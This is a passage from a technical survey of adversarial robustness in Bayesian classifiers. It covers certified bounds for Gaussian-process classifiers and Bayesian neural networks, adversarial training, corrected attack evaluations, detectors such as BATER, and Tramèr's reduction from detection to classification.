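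The last step puts these limits into the probit formula. The lowest probability of class 1 comes from the lowest mean, combined with the highest variance if that mean is positive or the lowest variance if it is negative. Suppose the mean lies between 0.5 and 2.5 and the variance between 0.1 and 1. The probability is then at least $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2}) = 0.64$ and at most $\Phi(2.5/\sqrt{1.1}) = 0.99$. The label is certified because the lower limit is above 0.5. If the lower limit on the mean were −0.2, the lowest probability would be 0.42 and the label would not be certified. It might still be safe, because these limits are looser than the true range.

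With two classes, the variance never changes the predicted label, so bounds on the mean are enough to certify the label. Smith and colleagues (2019) had already derived such guarantees from the latent mean alone, for attacks that change a limited number of features. Guaranteeing confidence also requires bounds on the variance, which take far more computation.

### Branch and bound

To tighten the limits, the algorithm splits the box in half along a randomly chosen feature and repeats the calculation for each half. It always works next on the box with the lowest limit. The true minimum can't be higher than the prediction at any actual input in the box, and the search stops when the lowest limit is within 0.01 of such a prediction. Patanè and colleagues prove that this takes a finite number of steps. Stopping early still gives a valid certificate if the limit is already above 0.5.

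However, the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of features that can change, as *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019), an early version of the work, also notes. Splitting the box once along each of ten pixels gives 1,024 boxes, and doing so for all 196 pixels of a 14×14 image gives about $10^{59}$. With more than two classes, the method also has to divide the space of latent scores into a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of classes. At a tolerance of 0.01, the grid needs on the order of a million cells for three classes and $10^{20}$ for ten.

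The experiments were therefore small. Patanè and colleagues trained GP classifiers on 1,000 images, shrunk to 14×14 pixels, to distinguish 3s from 8s (98% accuracy) and T-shirts from shirts (90%). They let only salient pixels change, ten in the examples they show, and chose them with SIFT, a standard feature detector. For spam, they reduced the 57 features to 11.

On one test input from each of these tasks and one from an artificial two-dimensional problem, they compared the limits with the single-step GP attack of Grosse and colleagues. As they enlarged the box, their method found adversarial examples for all four inputs. The attack found none for the artificial input or the handwritten 8, and it underestimated the possible damage for the shirt. Near the artificial input, the gradient pointed away from the decision boundary, so allowing larger changes didn't help the attack. Four inputs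 are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that some of the apparent robustness of GP classifiers to single-step attacks is due to the attack's weakness.

### How small the certified budgets are

Patanè and colleagues used budgets of 0.1 and 0.15 in their main comparisons. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing ten pixels by 0.15 moves an image by 0.47 in $L_2$ distance. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3, applied to all 196 pixels, allows a distance of 4.2, about nine times as much. Feng and colleagues say that certified robustness guarantees in general cover much smaller perturbations than the standard attacks use.

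Within these small boxes, Patanè and colleagues measured $p_{\max}(T) - p_{\min}(T)$, using their outer limits, for 50 test inputs per dataset. Expectation propagation gave a range about five times narrower than the Laplace approximation on the artificial data and on 3 against 8. The difference was smallest on spam. They conclude that a more accurate posterior makes a GP classifier more robust.

Another possible explanation is that Laplace tends to give less confident predictions, where the probit curve is steeper. An attack that lowers the input to $\Phi$ from 2.5 to 2 reduces the probability by 0.02, while an equal drop from 1.2 to 0.7 reduces it by 0.13. A narrower range can therefore reflect higher confidence rather than a more distant decision boundary.

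As the training set for sparse GPs grew from 250 to 7,500 images, the range narrowed with two of the three approximations, although one of these two became numerically unstable beyond 2,500 images. The number of inducing points had little effect on the range. Sparse GPs can also reduce the computation considerably, because the limits involve only the inducing points.

A forerunner of this work, *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli and colleagues, 2019), bounded the probability that a single function sampled from the GP stays nearly constant across the box. This is different from bounding how much the average of those functions changes, because sampled functions can vary a lot while their average hardly moves. According to Patanè and colleagues, the earlier method doesn't extend to classification, where the posterior isn't Gaussian.

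### Certificates for Bayesian neural networks

*Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) uses interval bound propagation, which takes a range for each input and bounds the output of every unit, one layer at a time. Suppose a unit has weight 2 on an input between 0.4 and 0.6, and weight −1 on an input between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output then lies between $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and $1.2 - 0.1 = 1.1$. Repeating this up to the last layer gives a lower limit on the probability of the correct class.

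These limits are safe but can be loose, because they ignore links between units. For example, if the next layer subtracts one unit from an identical one, and both lie between 0.5 and 1.1, the true difference is always zero, but the calculation allows anything from −0.6 to 0.6. Passing the test therefore guarantees that a network is safe, but a safe network can still fail it.

For a Bayesian network with a fixed set of sampled weights, averaging the lower bounds of the sampled networks gives a valid lower bound on the averaged prediction. For example, if three sampled networks assign the correct class probabilities of at least 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 throughout the box, their average is at least 0.7 throughout the box.

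Wicker and colleagues also train the network with this limit in place of the ordinary likelihood, so it learns to raise its worst-case probability for the correct class. Training on adversarial examples doesn't provide a guaranteed limit, because an attack may miss the worst input and so overestimate the worst-case probability.

Feng and colleagues found the same double softmax and averaged gradients in the code for the accompanying attacks. The published accuracy of an HMC network on FashionMNIST was 40% at an attack budget of 0.1, but they expect about 6% after corrections. These faults affect the measured accuracy under attack but not the certificates, which don't rely on an attack.

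### Adversarial training of Bayesian networks

Adversarial training creates new adversarial examples at each training step and teaches the network to label them correctly. Feng and colleagues consider it the only defence whose measured robustness at standard budgets has stood the test of time. Adv-BNN, introduced by Xuanqing Liu and colleagues in 2018, applies it to a variational Bayesian network. In outline, it maximises

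$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\omega)}\Big[\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n + \delta_n, \omega)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big],$$

where $\delta_n$ is the attack on example $n$, along with an extra regularisation term. Zimmermann found that the network's robustness dropped significantly when the attack used gradients averaged over the random weights. Feng and colleagues add that what remained might come entirely from the adversarial training. Uchendu and colleagues also trained Bayesian networks on iterative attacks and saw only small improvements.

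Doan and colleagues (2022) observed that training of this kind can make the posterior collapse onto a single mode, and they added an "information gain" term to the objective to prevent it. A collapse would especially harm detection, because the sampled networks' predictions would then rarely differ. The network could label more attacked images correctly while its uncertainty stayed low on those it still mislabeled.

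Feng and colleagues object that both methods are no longer Bayesian inference in the usual sense. The methods replace the training images with attacks that change as the network learns, so the variational objective no longer leads to the closest approximation of the true posterior. Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to the certified training of Wicker and colleagues.

The objection matters more for uncertainty than for accuracy. A user who only wants correct labels may not care whether the weights follow a true posterior. But mutual information is supposed to measure how much uncertainty about the weights remains given the data, and it can't be interpreted that way if training changes the data. Good performance could still justify the methods, but according to Feng and colleagues, these studies tested only accuracy under attack, not systems that use the uncertainty.

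Zhang and colleagues (2021) added a penalty called spectral expectation bound regularisation to the training loss. In the original test on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, their network's accuracy was 25.30% under FGSM and 3.64% under PGD. After Feng and colleagues corrected the attack, these fell to 8.63% and 0.04%. The original PGD attacked only one sampled network at a time, and its step size was given as 10,000 in the text and 100,000 in the reprinted code. Steps this large push each pixel to the edge of its allowed range, so the attack can't make fine adjustments. Even the uncorrected 3.64% was worse than guessing, so the penalty had never protected the network at this $\varepsilon$.

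### Treating the attacker as part of the model

In their unified framework, Arce and colleagues give the attacker a probability distribution. A "channel" $p(x' \mid x, \omega)$ describes which altered images $x'$ the attacker might produce from a clean image $x$. During training, the probability of a label is averaged over these images:

$$p_{\text{robust}}(y \mid x, \omega) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x, \omega)}\big[p(y \mid x', \omega)\big].$$

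If the channel always produces a single worst-case attack and the weights have a single value, this reduces to ordinary adversarial training. The framework partly addresses the objection of Feng and colleagues, because the posterior now belongs to a fully specified model. But that model is artificial because it assumes that each label depends on the altered image, although altering a picture of a digit doesn't change the digit's true label. In practice, Arce and colleagues also maximise a simpler lower bound on the variational objective.

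They also propose a defence for use after training that estimates the clean image behind an altered one. It treats every training image as a candidate, weights it by how likely the channel is to turn it into the observed image, and averages the predictions. The "offline" version weights all sampled networks equally, while the "online" version gives more weight to networks that explain the altered image better. Both need the whole training set at test time.

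The table gives accuracy on MNIST with an $L_2$ budget of 2, followed by the average negative log probability of the correct digit, where lower is better.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | PGD+ | Raising the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96%, 0.12 | 6%, 16.33 | 53%, 3.02 | 89%, 0.41 |
| Adversarial training, one-step attacks | 87%, 2.82 | 14%, 14.90 | 60%, 5.54 | 79%, 3.24 |
| One-step attacks plus random noise | 96%, 0.37 | 67%, 3.56 | 84%, 1.65 | 93%, 0.81 |
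| Mixture of attacks | 97%, 0.22 | 70%, 2.88 | 87%, 0.91 | 94%, 0.43 |
| Attacks generated by another network | 96%, 0.38 | 60%, 4.64 | 83%, 1.89 | 93%, 0.81 |
| Recovering the clean image, offline | 87%, 10.18 | 77%, 10.71 | 85%, 10.28 | 86%, 9.69 |
| Recovering the clean image, online | 89%, 3.46 | 81%, 4.10 | 84%, 3.68 | 88%, 3.38 |

All the trained defences in the table used half clean and half attacked images. Networks trained only on attacked images scored lower on clean digits, with 84% after training on noisy one-step attacks and 59% after training on generated ones.

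PGD+ here is a different attack from the one in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. It runs 25 steps of ordinary PGD and then 25 steps that raise the entropy, whereas theirs lowers it. Raising the entropy is probably why PGD+ did less damage here than plain PGD.

Adding noise to the one-step attacks raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%. Arce and colleagues credit the probabilistic treatment of the attacker, but their tables don't include a network trained on noise alone. Their adversarial training baseline is also weak, because the standard method uses many PGD steps. The mixture network had trained on several of the attacks it was tested on, including PGD. The 60% accuracy of the network trained on generated attacks is better evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks.

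The log probabilities are less encouraging than the accuracies. Under PGD, the mixture network scored 2.88, worse than the 2.30 of a uniform guess, even though it labelled 70% of the digits correctly. A correctly labelled digit can score at most 2.30, so the digits it got wrong must have averaged at least 4.2, which means the typical probability it gave the correct digit was no more than 0.015. This score alone doesn't show whether the entropy was high enough to reject the mislabelled digits.

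Arce and colleagues tested rejection on a mixture of digits and clothing images. They raised the entropy of the digits while attacking their labels, lowered the entropy of the clothing, and then kept the half of the images with the lowest entropy. The mixture network and the one trained on generated attacks had the highest accuracy at every attack strength. This suggests that training can protect uncertainty as well as labels, but they did not test attacks meant to give a digit a wrong label with low entropy.

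### Detectors that use random weights

Some researchers train a separate detector instead of thresholding the network's own uncertainty. LiBRe, by Deng and colleagues (2021), is a Bayesian module for detecting adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues describe it as an add-on to an existing network.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector called BATER. It passes an image through a variational network several times, records the values of all the units in selected hidden layers, and compares them with the values for training images of the predicted class. For instance, an attacked image of a truck that the network labels as a car may produce different hidden values from an image of a real car.

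The comparison uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which for two equally long lists of numbers is the average gap between corresponding entries after sorting both lists. The lists (0, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 4) have gaps of 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is 1. A logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images then uses the distances from several layers to classify an image as clean or attacked.

Li and colleagues report that BATER outperformed other detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, and that random weights worked better than fixed ones. They also designed attacks against the detector and describe its performance under them as reasonable. Feng and colleagues describe BATER as adding Gaussian noise to the weights of an ordinary network, while Li and colleagues say they train the weight distributions by variational inference.

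BATER's choice of layers depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD changed the later layers most, while the Carlini-Wagner attack had a clearer effect on some of the early ones. Li and colleagues select the layers that best separate clean images from adversarial examples, so an unfamiliar attack could mainly affect layers that the detector ignores.

They also prove, under a linear approximation, that random weights increase the distance between the outputs for a clean image and its attacked version. The same inequality holds when the change to the image is random noise or the difference between two similar clean images. Random weights could therefore also increase the distance between the outputs for similar clean images, so the proof doesn't show that attacks become easier to distinguish from ordinary variation.

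### Why a strong detector implies a strong classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) showed how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier. The construction starts with a system that accepts every clean image with the right label and never accepts a wrong label within distance $\varepsilon$ of a clean image. To classify an image that an attacker has moved by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the new classifier searches all the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that image.

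The search always succeeds because the original clean image is within the search radius. Any image it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, so its accepted label must be correct. A perfect detector at the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would therefore give a perfect classifier at 4/255. The argument applies to uncertainty thresholds as well as trained detectors like BATER.

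The classifier is impractical because it may have to search an enormous number of images for each prediction. The result therefore doesn't rule out a good detector in cases where nobody has found an equally good classifier that runs in reasonable time. Feng and colleagues draw the more modest conclusion that a claim to detect attacks reliably deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to classify them correctly.
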